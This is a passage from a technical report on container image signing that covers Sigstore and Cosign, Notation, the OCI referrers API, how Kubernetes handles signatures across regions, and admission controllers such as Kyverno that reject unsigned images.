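*Speranza* (2023) reports that proposals to add Sigstore to the Ruby and Rust package registries had stalled partly because of privacy concerns. It offers an alternative in which the registry stores a commitment, a number that fixes the owner's identity without revealing it. In one common scheme, the commitment to identity *x* is

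*C* = *g*ˣ*h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are public values and *r* is a random secret. Two commitments to the same identity look unrelated because each has its own *r*. If one is divided by the other, however, *g*ˣ cancels out and only a power of *h* remains. A signer who can prove knowledge of the exponent has shown that the certificate and the registry's record belong to the same person, without naming that person. The certificate authority and the package registry still learn the identity, so this protects signers mainly from the public.

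Automated signing avoids part of the problem because the log shows a workflow or service account instead of a personal address. This suits open-source projects, whose repositories are already public, but a company with private code may not want the log to reveal its project names and release times. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads* notes that attackers have searched similar logs of website certificates to find new targets.

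Companies can run a private Sigstore service or sign with their own keys. But since version 2.0, Cosign has sent signatures to the Rekor log by default even when the publisher uses an ordinary key pair, so publishers of private images have to switch this off. Their users then have to turn off the log check with an option that has "insecure" in its name.

### Logs that somebody has to read

If an attacker takes over the payroll project's GitHub account and signs malware, verification succeeds and the log accurately records the signing. The public log helps only if someone at the project notices an entry they can't explain. Sigstore states that misbehavior by Fulcio or Rekor might also go undetected if no outsiders monitor the logs.

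Anyone can check that the log only gains entries and that existing ones never change, and Purdue University runs a monitor that does this for everybody. But only the payroll developers know which releases they made, so they have to watch the log for entries under their own identity. Sigstore provides a program for this, rekor-monitor. Trail of Bits was still preparing it for production use in December 2025, more than three years after Sigstore's public services became generally available, according to the company's *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). A report from Sigstore (2026) describes a monitoring website as work in progress. So for most of Sigstore's history, publishers who wanted to benefit from the log had to rely on immature tools.

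An alert also doesn't invalidate the malicious signature. In *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths*, Chainguard, a company that sells signed images, defends the lack of ordinary revocation. It calls short-lived certificates a form of implicit revocation and points out that the log can be used to find exactly what someone signed. This is a good answer for a stolen one-time key, which becomes useless within minutes, but it doesn't deal with a signature the attacker made while the certificate was valid. Cosign will accept that signature for years unless users block the image's digest or stop accepting the identity, and Sigstore leaves that to them.

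After a break-in, the log still lets the payroll developers list every signature made under their identity and tell users which digests to avoid. Content Trust and Notation don't give publishers this ability, because a thief with a stolen ordinary key can sign images privately and leave no record.

### Version 3 and the single-file bundle

By 2025, Cosign had fallen behind Sigstore's own libraries for programming languages. Package registries such as PyPI and Maven Central already accepted Sigstore signatures in a newer format, which Cosign could read only with special options. Sigstore released Cosign 3 in October 2025 and turned on support for this format by default (Sigstore, *Cosign v3 is now available*).

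The main file format in Cosign version 3 is the bundle, a single file that contains the signature, the certificate or a reference to the public key, and the proofs from the Rekor log. Older versions of Cosign spread this material over several files or fields. With a bundle, a user can verify a signature without contacting Rekor, and other Sigstore programs can read the same file. The user also needs a trusted root file, which contains the public keys of Sigstore's services. A third file, the signing configuration, lists the addresses of the services, so Sigstore can move them without releasing new software. Version 3 also changed how Cosign attaches signatures to images in a registry.

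Developers can still choose the old formats in version 3 but will not be able to in version 4. Sigstore expects to remove roughly half of Cosign's command-line options. In July 2026, the release notes for version 3.1.2 stated that work on version 4 would start soon and that support for version 3 would continue. GitLab's *chore(deps): update dependency sigstore/cosign to v3* reproduces these notes.

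Sigstore is also widening its choice of algorithms. Its developers had fixed ECDSA with P-256 in most of the system because letting programs negotiate algorithms can cause errors like the one auditors found in Notary in 2015. But a fixed algorithm is difficult to replace if quantum computers make it unsafe. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a compromise in which the operators of Fulcio and Rekor decide which algorithms to permit and users choose from those.

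### A new log that is not yet the default

Sigstore finished a redesigned log, Rekor v2, in the same month as Cosign 3. It stores the Merkle tree in fixed blocks called tiles, which ordinary web caches can deliver, so it is cheaper to run than the first version's database. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* also announced plans for witnesses, independent parties that sign the log's root only after checking that no existing entries have been changed or removed. Witnesses would make it much harder for the operators to show different logs to different users.

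Rekor v2 no longer supplies the trusted time, so Cosign gets a signed timestamp from a separate service, using the same standard as Notation. Previously, an attacker who had kept the private key from an old certificate could use a compromised Rekor server to backdate a new signature. Now the attacker also needs a false timestamp from the separate service.

Sigstore planned to make its new log, Rekor v2, the default for everyone, but now intends to keep its public service on the first version for the foreseeable future. Rekor v2 requires changes that older verification programs can't handle, and the move to quantum-resistant signatures will require more, so the developers hope to disrupt users only once. Projects can opt in, and NVIDIA has done so for one of its tools, according to its *Rekor v2 Signing*. Until the default changes, most public signatures will continue to depend on Rekor for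 both the record of the signature and the time of signing.

### Flaws in verification

Cosign has to confirm that an image, a signature, a certificate and a log receipt are each genuine and that they belong together. Several of its security flaws came from mistakes in matching them. In February 2022, Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Cosign* (2022) described a flaw that let a signer falsely claim that Rekor had recorded a signature. Later that year, the developers corrected related faults in how Cosign verified separate files. According to Intruder, the program could accept a log receipt for a different signature and in some cases ignored the identity the user had specified.

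A similar fault became public in January 2026. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, Cosign could accept a bundle with a genuine log entry for something unrelated. An attacker needed a stolen identity or key to exploit this, but could then keep the malicious signature out of the log, where the owner might have seen it.

The flaw fixed in August 2026 was more serious for the people it affected, because the attacker didn't need to steal anything. It was in the handling of an older bundle format for separate files. If the bundle contained a plain public key where Cosign expected a certificate, Cosign used that key and skipped the check of the signer's identity. An attacker could therefore sign a file with any key and have Cosign report success. The attacker's key could even override one the user had supplied. Docker's *GHSA-fx35-mq7g-6g98* states that the flaw did not affect container image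 verification or the new bundle format. The developers fixed it in version 3.1.3 and, as NewReleases' *github sigstore/cosign v2.6.5* records, in the older 2.6 series.

Other flaws involved incomplete checks of a single object. SUSE's *Package Release Info* lists a February 2026 fix for certificates that remained valid longer than the authority that issued them. In April, the developers fixed a flaw that could make Cosign accept an attestation of the wrong type. OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026) rates that flaw as moderate.

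According to the release notes, the January flaw also involved the handling of old bundles, which is a good argument for removing the old formats in version 4. The developers fixed unmatched log entries in 2022 but had to fix them again four years later, which is less reassuring. Keyless verification requires more comparisons than checking a signature against one known key, so programmers have more chances to miss one.

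### Cosign and Notation compared

Keyless Cosign is the easier choice for a public project that already builds its software on a service such as GitHub Actions, because the project doesn't have to manage certificates or store keys. Notation is a better fit for a company that has its own certificate authority, wants to revoke certificates and doesn't want to publish its signing activity. Cosign with an ordinary key needs the least infrastructure, but the company has to distribute and replace the keys itself.

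| | Cosign, keyless | Cosign with a key pair | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An email address, service account or build workflow, confirmed by a login provider | None beyond the public key, which the user must already have | The name and organization in a certificate, checked against a trust policy |
| Keys | A new key for each signature, held only in memory | A lasting key in an encrypted file, hardware device or cloud key service | A lasting key, usually in a key vault, or a signing service |
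| Time | Rekor or a timestamp service must show that the certificate was valid at signing | Not needed to check the signature | The signer's clock, or an optional timestamp from an independent service |
| Revocation | None for certificates; users block a digest or stop accepting an identity | None; users replace the public key | Online checks or revocation lists for certificates, but not for single images |
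| Privacy | The public log permanently shows the identity and the signed hash | The public log shows the key and the signed hash, unless the publisher turns logging off | No public log; anyone who can read the signature can see the certificate |
| Offline use | Verification works with a bundle and saved Sigstore keys; signing needs a connection to Sigstore or a private copy of it | Signing and verification both work if the publisher turns logging off | Verification works with installed certificates, but there is no built-in way to check revocation inside an isolated network |

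## How signatures came to be stored in the registry beside the image

Cosign and Notation both store signatures in the same registry as the image, so nobody has to run the separate server that Notary v1 required. But the client has to find the signatures, and the image can't contain a pointer to them.

Under version 1.0 of the OCI registry standard, a client could fetch a manifest by digest or tag and list the tags in a repository, but it couldn't look up which other objects referred to a given image. Cosign worked around this with a naming convention, and the OCI later added the missing lookup.

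### A tag made from the digest

Cosign stored an image's signatures under a tag made from the image's digest, with the colon replaced by a hyphen and ".sig" added. For example, the tag for sha256:21ed… was sha256-21ed….sig. Anyone who had the image could work out this tag and request it like any other. Attestations had a similar tag that ended in ".att".

Cosign's signatures worked on nearly every registry at once because each one looked like another small image. Sigstore's *Registry Support* lists twelve registries and registry products that the developers tested successfully, including those of Amazon, GitHub and GitLab. Users could also have Cosign store signatures in a different repository, which helps someone who can download an image but can't upload to its repository.

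The registry had no record that the image and its signature belonged together. If the publisher deleted the image, the signature stayed behind. Dolitsky, who helped develop the replacement, also complained that the long tags cluttered the list next to useful ones such as "latest", and that Cosign had to send many requests. No OCI standard described the tag names, so every other tool needed special code to handle them.

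Signatures could also get lost. Suppose a build server and a security team sign the same image at the same time. Each downloads the existing list of signatures, adds its own and uploads the result. The second upload replaces the first, so the signature added in the first upload is lost.

Tekton is a build system for Kubernetes, and its Chains component signs what it builds. Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format* describes a further problem with attestations. Cosign kept all of an image's attestations in one manifest, and each addition changed the manifest's digest, so there was no lasting way to refer to a single attestation.

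### The subject field

The OCI released version 1.1 of its image and registry standards on 15 February 2024. A signature's manifest can now include a "subject" field with the digest of the image it belongs to. The example below adapts the sample in the Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) to a Cosign signature. The digests are shortened, and the notes after the slashes are not part of the file.

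```
{
  "schemaVersion": 2,
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.oci.image.manifest.v1+json",
                             // same format as an image manifest
  "artifactType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
                             // but the content is a Sigstore bundle
  "config": {                // required field, with an empty placeholder
    "mediaType": "application/vnd.oci.empty.v1+json",
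    "digest": "sha256:4413…",
    "size": 2
  },
  "layers": [{               // the file that contains the signature
    "mediaType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
    "digest": "sha256:7b0e…",
    "size": 4971
  }],
  "subject": {               // the signed image
    "mediaType": "application/vnd.oci.image.manifest.v1+json",
    "digest": "sha256:21ed…",
    "size": 1769
  }
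}
```

A signature is described with an image manifest that has an empty configuration and a single "layer". Early drafts of version 1.1 instead had a separate manifest type for such objects, but existing registries reject types they don't recognize. Some developers started producing the new type long before registries could accept it, and the OCI withdrew it. According to the Notary Project, Notation's developers removed the option to create manifests of this type shortly before version 1.0, but Notation could still read signatures that used them.

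### How a client finds a signature

The second part of the change is the referrers API, which lists the objects whose subject is a given image. Suppose a user verifies payroll:2.1, whose digest is 21ed….

1. The client requests the tag, receives the manifest and computes its digest.
2. It sends the registry the request `GET /v2/payroll/referrers/sha256:21ed…`.
3. The registry replies with an index, the same kind of document that lists an image's platforms. Each entry gives the digest, size and type of one attached object, along with any annotations.
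4. The client picks the entries of the type it needs.
5. It downloads the manifest of each signature by digest, then the signature file, and verifies the signature.

In the fourth step, the client can ask the registry to return only one type, but registries don't have to support this. The Open Container Initiative's *Summary of Upcoming Changes in OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1* (2023) explains that a registry has to confirm any filtering in a response header. Without that header, the client has to filter the list itself.

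A registry that supports the API returns the success code 200 even if the list is empty. An older registry typically returns the error 404, and the client then requests the tag sha256-21ed…, without ".sig", which should point to an identical list.

Clients have to maintain this fallback tag themselves. When a client uploads a signature, a modern registry confirms in a header that it has processed the subject field. If the header is missing, the client downloads the list under the fallback tag, adds an entry and uploads the updated list. Two clients that do this at once can still lose a signature, as with Cosign's old tags, but each image needs only one extra tag.

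Dolitsky demonstrated both cases in 2023 by attaching a list of software components to the same image on two local registries. On Distribution 2.8.1, which lacked the API, the repository had two tags afterward, "latest" and the fallback. On zot, which supported the API, the repository had only "latest", and Cosign found the list through the API.

The subject field only helps a client find signatures. Anyone who can upload to the repository can attach an object to any image in it, so the client still has to check who signed and which digest they signed.

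Finding several attachments at once can also cause mistakes. Cosign now gives signatures and attestations the same type and distinguishes them by an annotation. Tekton warns that when a user verifies an image with a public key, `cosign verify` succeeds if any of these objects is valid, so it can succeed because of a valid attestation even when the signature is broken. A script therefore has to check the output for an entry of the signature type, as well as whether the command succeeded.

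### Which registries support the API

Most of the large registries support the referrers API. AWS describes support in Amazon's registry, Red Hat describes it in Quay.io, and JFrog's *Use Referrers REST API to Discover OCI References* describes it in Artifactory. Microsoft added the API to Azure's registry while version 1.1 was still a release candidate. In April 2026, a developer who writes as k-candidate also listed Harbor and Google's Artifact Registry as supporting it.

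GitHub's registry appears to be the main exception. Stella Ops' *OCI Referrers API Registry Compatibility* (February 2026) reports that GitHub doesn't offer the lookup, and that GitLab and Docker Hub store the subject field but don't let clients search by it. This is weak evidence, based partly on forum threads, and Stella Ops' *Registry Compatibility Matrix* instead rates Docker Hub's support as partial. Red Hat has an unresolved request to add the API to the proxies in front of its product registry, registry.redhat.io.

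Cosign users on a registry without the API probably don't need to switch back to the old signature format and the ".sig" tag, although Sigstore's *OCI and Referrers* says they must. According to Tekton, the programming library that Chains and Cosign both use creates the fallback tag automatically. k-candidate signed an image with Cosign 3.0.4 on a local registry from the same 2.x series of Distribution that Dolitsky had used, and the signature verified both there and after copying to Docker Hub.

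Some registries accept a signature but then don't return it when a client looks for it. Tekton recommends the old tags for those.

### When the tools switched

| Tool | Where it stores signatures by default | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Cosign 1 and 2 | A tag ending in ".sig" | 2021 |
| Notation 1.x | A list under the fallback tag | 2023 |
| Notation 2.0 alpha | Attached through the subject field, with no extra tag if the registry supports the API | Spring 2025 |
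| Cosign 3 | Attached through the subject field | October 2025 |
| Tekton Chains | Tags ending in ".sig" and ".att", with the new method optional | No change so far |

The Notary Project chose the fallback tag for compatibility, and Notation 1.3.2 still creates it on registries that don't need it. During verification, Notation tries the API first and then the fallback tag, according to the Notary Project's *Notation v1.2.0*. Cosign 3.1 can verify both the old and the new format and tries to detect which one an image has.

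Older policies in Kyverno, which checks images in Kubernetes clusters, look only for the ".sig" tag. If a publisher upgrades to Cosign 3 without warning, those policies will find no signature on a correctly signed image.

### Copying an image with its signatures

Unlike a Content Trust signature, a Cosign or Notation signature remains valid when a company copies the image to its own registry, but someone has to copy the signature as well.

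Ordinary tools for copying images between registries often don't copy the signatures. Attested Delivery's *Attestation-Preserving Digest Promotion* (2026), a design document for a software release process, points out that the common command `crane cp` copies only the manifest and layers, so the signatures and attestations stay in the source registry. Amazon's registry can replicate attached objects between regions, but only if they reached the first region.

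A cluster that requires signatures will then reject the copy, which at least reveals the mistake. If nothing checks signatures, the company may not notice they are missing until it turns enforcement on, and by then the source registry may have deleted the originals.

Sigstore deprecated Cosign's own copy command in February 2026. k-candidate had found that the command no longer worked properly and instead used `oras copy -r`, which copies an image along with everything attached to it. After the copy, the signature and a signed vulnerability report both verified on Docker Hub.

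Signatures stored under the old tags need different handling. Under the instructions for OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's OpenShift, administrators copy the ".sig" tag with a separate command. A company that uses images from many publishers may need both methods for several years.

Cleanup rules are another risk to signatures. Administrators often set them to delete untagged objects to save space, and a signature attached through the subject field has no tag. Stella Ops advises Amazon users to account for signatures explicitly in these rules.

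### How Kubernetes copied signatures to 22 regions

The tag method can cause problems for a large publisher such as Kubernetes. According to Kubernetes (2023), the project has signed its images since version 1.24. Users download them from registry.k8s.io, where a small program called archeio redirects each request to the nearest of 22 regional registries at Google. A user in Europe might get an image from London, and a user in Asia from Taiwan.

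Archeio redirected signature requests in the same way. If the project had uploaded a signature to only one region, verification would have failed for everyone whose requests went to another region, so the project's release tool copied every ".sig" and ".att" tag to all the regions.

This caused trouble in early 2023. Release manager Marko Mudrinić told users in February that some images in four new releases, including 1.26.2, had no signatures because the project had exceeded Sigstore's rate limits. The next three releases were also missing signatures for some images, this time because the project had hit the limits of Google's registry, which made publishing fail partway. The affected images worked, but Cosign reported them as unsigned, and the team had to build a tool to sign them afterwards.

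On 18 March 2023, a developer reported on the Kubernetes issue tracker that signatures did not match across geographic locations. When a signature was missing from some regions, the same command could succeed or fail depending only on the user's location. An administrator who saw such a failure couldn't easily distinguish it from an attack.

The Kubernetes project rewrote its release tool in early 2026. Its article *The Invisible Rewrite* reports that the tool had been checking 46,000 groups of images across more than 20 mirrors, or over 900,000 combinations. About 57% of the images had no signature to copy because the project had published them before it started signing.

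The developers made the tool skip those images and check the main registry for a signature before looking through the mirrors. Checking the main registry first was enough to cut the work from about 17 hours to about 15 minutes when most signatures were already in place. They also moved copying into a separate job, because it had been using the same limited number of requests as signing and had caused most of the failures in production.

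Even then, the separate job ran every two hours on weekdays and made thousands of requests each time. Kubernetes removed it in June 2026, after the developers realized that regional copies speed up downloads of large image layers but make no noticeable difference for a signature of a few kilobytes. They changed archeio to send every request for a ".sig" or ".att" tag to one registry in the central United States, while image downloads still go to the nearest region.

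They made the change in an order that kept verification working. They added the new routing, deployed it everywhere, and confirmed that Cosign could verify images through it before removing the copying code and the scheduled job. Users didn't have to change anything, and they deleted more than 1,200 lines of code from the project.

However, verification now depends on a single region. If it fails, users can still download images but can't verify them. The Kubernetes project considers this acceptable because Google's service is reliable and such an outage would disrupt much else. That is reasonable for someone who checks an image by hand, but a cluster in Europe that rejects unverified images could be unable to start new Kubernetes components because of a failure in the United States.

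The new routing also works only for the old tags. Cosign 3 attaches signatures through the subject field, and requests to the referrers API don't match archeio's pattern. As its users move to the new method, Kubernetes plans to replace the pattern with routing that recognizes these requests.

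## Making registries and Kubernetes refuse unsigned images

An unsigned image runs just as well as a signed one unless the registry refuses to serve it, the Kubernetes cluster rejects the request to run it, or the machine that downloads it refuses to start it.

### Rules in the registry

Harbor, an open-source registry that companies run themselves, groups repositories into projects. Harbor's *Implementing Content Trust* explains that each project has one checkbox for Cosign and one for Notation. If an administrator ticks one, Harbor blocks downloads of any image in the project that lacks that kind of signature. If both are ticked, an image needs both signatures.

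Harbor earlier had a similar rule for Notary v1, which *TUF, Notary, and Harbor Registry* (2020) demonstrates. Such a rule works even if the client doesn't check signatures. Kubernetes nodes never checked Content Trust signatures, but they couldn't run an unsigned image from a registry that blocked its download.

Zoller, who tried the Cosign version of the rule in 2022, points out that Harbor checks only that an image has a signature, not whose it is. Harbor also accepts uploads of unsigned images and blocks only the download. An attacker with a stolen password for the payroll project could therefore upload malware and sign it with a new key, and Harbor would allow the download. Zoller paired Harbor with Kyverno, which checks inside the cluster whose signature it is. Used alone, Harbor's rule mostly catches mistakes, such as a build that skipped signing.

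Cloud providers can also do the signing. Microsoft suggests checking signatures from its managed signing service both in the cluster and in build pipelines, where developers add their own code to someone else's base image. Amazon's registry can sign images automatically as they arrive. This removes the chore that kept many publishers from signing images, but the signature shows only that someone with valid credentials, possibly stolen, uploaded the image.

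### A policy for the cluster

Inside Kubernetes, an admission controller can make a more informed decision because the administrator tells it which signers to expect. The Kyverno policy below adapts the samples in Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* to a company that signs all its images with one Cosign key. Kyverno ignores the comments after the # signs.

```
apiVersion: policies.kyverno.io/v1
kind: ImageValidatingPolicy
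metadata:
  name: company-images-signed
spec:
  validationActions: [Deny]     # "Audit" would only record failures
  failurePolicy: Fail           # refuse if Kyverno doesn't answer
  webhookConfiguration:
    timeoutSeconds: 15          # how long to wait for the answer
  matchConstraints:             # check requests to create or change pods
    resourceRules:
      - apiGroups: ['']
        apiVersions: ['v1']
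        operations: ['CREATE', 'UPDATE']
        resources: ['pods']
  matchImageReferences:         # only images from this registry
    - glob: 'registry.example.com/*'
  validationConfigurations:
    mutateDigest: true          # replace a movable tag with a digest
  attestors:                    # whose signature to accept
    - name: company
      cosign:
        key:
          data: |
            -----BEGIN PUBLIC KEY-----
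            ...
            -----END PUBLIC KEY-----
  validations:                  # every image needs a valid signature
    - expression: >-
        images.containers.map(image,
        verifyImageSignatures(image, [attestors.company])).all(e, e > 0)
      message: 'image must have a company signature'
```

A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, usually one container or a few that belong together. Suppose a developer asks the cluster to start a pod from the image registry.example.com/payroll:2.1.

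1. The API server, the component that receives every request to the cluster, checks that the developer may create pods. It then sends the request to Kyverno and waits up to 15 seconds.
2. Kyverno collects the image names in the request and compares them with the pattern in the policy. The payroll image matches.
3. It asks the registry which digest the tag 2.1 points to and receives 21ed….
4. It fetches the signatures attached to 21ed…, checks them with the company's public key, and compares the digest in each signature with 21ed…. The policy requires at least one valid signature for every image in the pod.
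5. It adds the digest 21ed… to the image's name in the request.
6. The API server saves the changed request, and Kubernetes picks a machine, which downloads the image by digest. If the check failed, the API server saves nothing and the developer sees the message at the end of the policy.

Kyverno needs its own access to a private registry. This type of policy doesn't use the credentials listed in the pod, so an administrator has to name them in the policy and copy them to Kyverno's namespace. Otherwise, a correctly signed image can fail the check even though the node could have pulled it.

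The sample policy also leaves images from any other registry unchecked, because they don't match its pattern. Administrators usually close this gap with a second policy that permits only certain registries.

### When a tag moves after the check

The fifth step is easy to overlook, but the others achieve little without it. Suppose Kyverno approved payroll:2.1 at noon and left the tag in the request. At 12:05 an attacker with access to the registry points the tag at a malicious image, 8c4f…, and at 12:06 the machine downloads payroll:2.1 and receives the malicious image, which nobody checked. The danger lasts as long as the pod's definition, because another machine may download the tag weeks later to replace a failed container.

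When the request includes the digest, the machine accepts only 21ed…. For this reason, Kyverno's older image rules also add the digest by default. The Kubernetes project similarly suggests that people who verify its images by hand put the digest in the pod's definition after the check.

The controller must also look up the tag only once. Kyverno versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4 requested the tag's digest from the registry twice (Kyverno, 2022). A malicious registry could return the digest of a signed image the first time and of an unsigned one the second, and the unsigned image would run. Ben Hirschberg of the security company ARMO reported the flaw on 14 December 2022, and Kyverno released a fix a week later.

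Allowing images only from a list of trusted registries stops an attacker who uses a malicious proxy, but not one who takes over a trusted registry. Kyverno wrote that this requirement would have prevented the attack, although its own account also mentions the takeover of a trusted registry.

The rewrite also doesn't solve the problem of old images. If the attacker moves redis:3 back to the vulnerable 3.2.10 before the request arrives, the controller finds a genuine signature and pins that version.

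### From Portieris to Kyverno

The first controllers used Docker Content Trust. IBM's Portieris looked up the requested tag in Notary and wrote the signed digest into the request. Connaisseur, another open-source controller, did the same but applied stricter rules than Docker's own client.

Connaisseur's *Notary (V1) / DCT* explains that an administrator must enter the publisher's root key in advance, so a new cluster doesn't have to trust the first key it sees. Connaisseur checks the chain of TUF files from that key and looks for digests signed for the requested tag. If it finds exactly one, it changes the request to use that digest and admits it. Otherwise, it rejects the request. An administrator can also require signatures from all of several signers, for example one from the security scan and one from the license check.

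For public images, however, the administrator first has to get the root key. Connaisseur provides a program that fetches it from the Notary server. This is still trust on first use, but the administrator does it once for the whole cluster and can compare the key with another source.

The later controllers read signatures from the registry. Sigstore's policy-controller was made for Cosign signatures and attestations. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, an image must satisfy every policy that matches its name, but a signature from any one of the signers listed in a policy is enough to satisfy it. A company can therefore write two policies to require signatures from both the publisher and its own security team, which Notation's trust policy doesn't allow.

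By default, policy-controller rejects an image that no policy matches, whereas the Kyverno policy above ignores it. Chainguard's *How to Install Policy Controller* shows the resulting error for a test image, with the tag "latest" already replaced by a digest. Policy-controller also checks requests at a higher level than pods, such as Deployments, which most users create to keep a certain number of identical pods running. If it checked only pods, Kubernetes would accept the Deployment and then fail to start any pods, which would confuse the user.

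According to Sigstore, policy-controller can read attestations in the new bundle format but can't read plain signatures in that format, so it may reject images signed with Cosign 3's default settings.

Kyverno is a general policy tool that can verify both Cosign and Notation signatures. CNCF's *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026) reports that it reached the foundation's highest level of maturity in March 2026. Kyverno (2026) deprecated the older policy type, ClusterPolicy, in August and planned to remove it in version 1.20, expected in November. Administrators have to convert their old image rules to the type shown above before they upgrade, or they could lose the signature check.

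Ratify verifies signatures and usually leaves the decision to admit or reject a pod to Gatekeeper, another general policy tool. Gatekeeper's rule language can't fetch outside data when it changes a request, so Gatekeeper uses external data providers, which are separate programs that look up digests or check signatures and return the result. Ratify is one of these providers.

Microsoft's *Ratify container supply chain in Kubernetes* (2021) describes how Ratify uses plugins for different kinds of evidence: Notation and Cosign signatures, lists of software components, and vulnerability reports. CNCF's *Announcing Ratify v1.4.0* (2025) reports that the release added checks of certificate revocation lists, using Notation's code. The Notary Project took over Ratify in 2025, so it now maintains both a signing tool and a program that enforces its signatures.

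Binary Authorization, a managed service in Google Cloud, uses signed approvals to decide whether an image can be deployed. After a step such as a test or a security review, a signer, which Google calls an attestor, signs a statement about the image's digest. The policy lists the attestors an image needs. When a policy requires these statements, users must request the image by digest, so moving a tag can't change which image they get.

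For the dates of recent code changes, the table uses Ecosyste.ms and API Evangelist, a directory of software tools.

| Controller | What it verifies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Portieris | Notary v1 signatures, and Red Hat's simple signing | Loses Docker Hub's Notary data on 8 December |
| Connaisseur | Notary v1 and Cosign signatures | Last known code change in November 2025; also loses Docker Hub's Notary data |
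| Policy-controller | Cosign signatures and attestations | Code changes in August; the documentation still describes it as under development |
| Kyverno | Cosign and Notation signatures, and attestations | Graduated CNCF project; older image rules on their way out |
| Ratify with Gatekeeper | Notation and Cosign signatures, and other evidence through plugins | Code changes in October, according to API Evangelist |
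| Binary Authorization | Statements by approved attestors | Managed service for Google's customers |

Docker warns that the shutdown affects clusters whose controllers check Content Trust signatures. These clusters will probably reject new pods that use images signed with Content Trust until an administrator changes the rule. Docker recommends Kyverno to users of Cosign and Ratify to users of Notation. Kyma's *K8s image authenticity validator* states that Warden, another controller that checked Notary signatures, is no longer maintained.

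Some commercial versions are still in preview. Red Hat offers policy-controller only as a Technology Preview, according to *RHSA-2026:3296* (2026). Microsoft's *Image Integrity*, a Ratify-based service for Azure's Kubernetes clusters, is also in preview, five years after Microsoft introduced Ratify.

### Exempt namespaces and outside images

Few clusters can require signatures everywhere at once, so administrators often start with one or two namespaces, which are named areas of a cluster for different teams or purposes. By default, policy-controller checks only namespaces with a certain label. An administrator can instead have it check every namespace except those with an exemption label, but Sigstore warns that this may cause "some grief in system namespaces", where Kubernetes keeps its own components.

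Under the default, anyone who can create a namespace can run unsigned images in it by leaving the label off. If the rule is reversed, anyone who can add a label can grant an exemption. A company that wants to enforce signing therefore has to restrict who can create namespaces and who can label them.

Kyverno policies can apply to a single namespace, so a team can require signatures from its own build system without needing permissions over the whole cluster. Kyverno also has policy exceptions, which exempt certain images or requests without changing the policy. The exceptions are kept in separate files, which makes them easier to find and review.

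Outside images are the usual reason for exceptions. For example, a monitoring tool may add a helper container to every pod, using an image its publisher never signed. An administrator can write a policy-controller rule that admits every image from a particular registry without checking for a signature, but this means trusting everyone who can upload there. It is safer to exempt a single digest, or to copy the image into the company's registry and sign the copy, but someone has to repeat this for each update.

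Policy-controller requires an image to satisfy every policy that matches it, so an administrator can also start with a rule that passes everything and add stricter rules for particular images. A company can protect its payroll system this way long before dealing with the hundreds of other images it runs.

### Warning, blocking and outages

Most controllers can report a failure without blocking the image. Kyverno and Microsoft Azure's Ratify setup both call this Audit and the alternative Deny. In Azure, Audit admits an unsigned image and marks it as noncompliant. Policy-controller can warn about an image that no policy matches.

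A few weeks of warnings are useful because they reveal forgotten images, such as a nightly job, an old database or a helper container. But an attacker's image would also run during those weeks. Warnings protect a company only if somebody reads them quickly enough to stop the pod, and there is a real risk that the temporary setting will become permanent.

Administrators face a harder choice about what Kubernetes should do when the controller doesn't answer. `Fail` rejects the request, and `Ignore` admits it unchecked. With `Fail`, a controller outage prevents new pods from starting wherever the rule applies. Such outages tend to come when new pods are needed, because a broken machine can take down both the controller and pods that Kubernetes then has to replace on other machines.

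The controller can even block its own restart if the rule covers its namespace and all its copies have stopped, because the API server needs a response from the controller before it can start a new copy. Administrators therefore normally exempt that namespace and run several copies on different machines.

Ignore avoids these outages, but anyone who can crash or overload the controller can then run unsigned images. Ada Logics' *Kyverno 2023 Security Audit Report* (2023) lists six numbered flaws in image verification, four of which let an attacker cause a denial of service, for example with a malicious signature. Such a flaw stops deployments under Fail, but can let unsigned images run under Ignore.

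Neither of the two settings determines what happens when the registry is down. The controller may be running normally but unable to fetch a signature, and rejecting the image is then reasonable. A cluster that requires signatures therefore depends on every place where they are stored. For Kubernetes' own images, that includes the single region in the United States. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping images and signatures in a registry close to the cluster.

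For most production systems, Fail is the better setting for the few namespaces that hold valuable data, but only after a period of warnings. A different setting may be reasonable for a cluster that must keep running no matter what, such as one that controls machinery.

### Flaws in the controllers

Ada Logics also found a more serious problem in Kyverno in 2023. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-47630* (2023), an attacker could control which digest Kyverno's users received, but only after compromising the registry. The developers fixed the flaws before the audit ended.

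Nirmata's *v1.18*, from October 2026, gives a much longer list of corrections to the company's commercial edition of Kyverno, which shares its code with the open-source version. One critical flaw was in how Kyverno saved passing results to avoid repeating checks. It could save an image's result under a tag, so if the tag later moved to a different image, Kyverno could accept that image based on the old result. The corrected version saves results only for digests.

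Other updates fixed checks that Kyverno skipped or applied too loosely. Kyverno could accept a certificate with no identity even though the policy named one. An exception for one image could exempt every image in the same pod. In one step, Kyverno relied on a record of an earlier check instead of verifying the image again.

The saved results are worrying because Kyverno had a closely related flaw in 2022. Both times, the code treated a tag as if it always referred to the same image. Kyverno is also a powerful program, and several other flaws in the October list let a user confined to one namespace reach data in others. An admission controller gives attackers another target, so administrators need to update it at least as promptly as the software it protects. But a cluster without one runs unsigned images even when there is no flaw to exploit.

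### Waiting before a new image may run

A controller can also take the age of a signature into account. In *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, Fotiou and colleagues built a signing system on Sigstore's components and used Kyverno to enforce it. Their design admits an image with digest *d*, signature σ and certificate *C* only if four conditions hold:

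1. Verify(*pk*, *d*, σ) succeeds, where *pk* is the public key in *C*.
2. The trusted certificate authority issued *C*, and the identity in *C* belongs to *A*, the set of permitted signers.
3. The proof that the public log contains the signature is valid.
4. The time in the log falls within the certificate's validity period, as Cosign also requires.

Fotiou and colleagues call the fourth condition freshness and write that it prevents the replay of stale signatures. But it rejects only signatures logged outside their certificate's short lifetime, so the old redis:3.2.10 would still pass.

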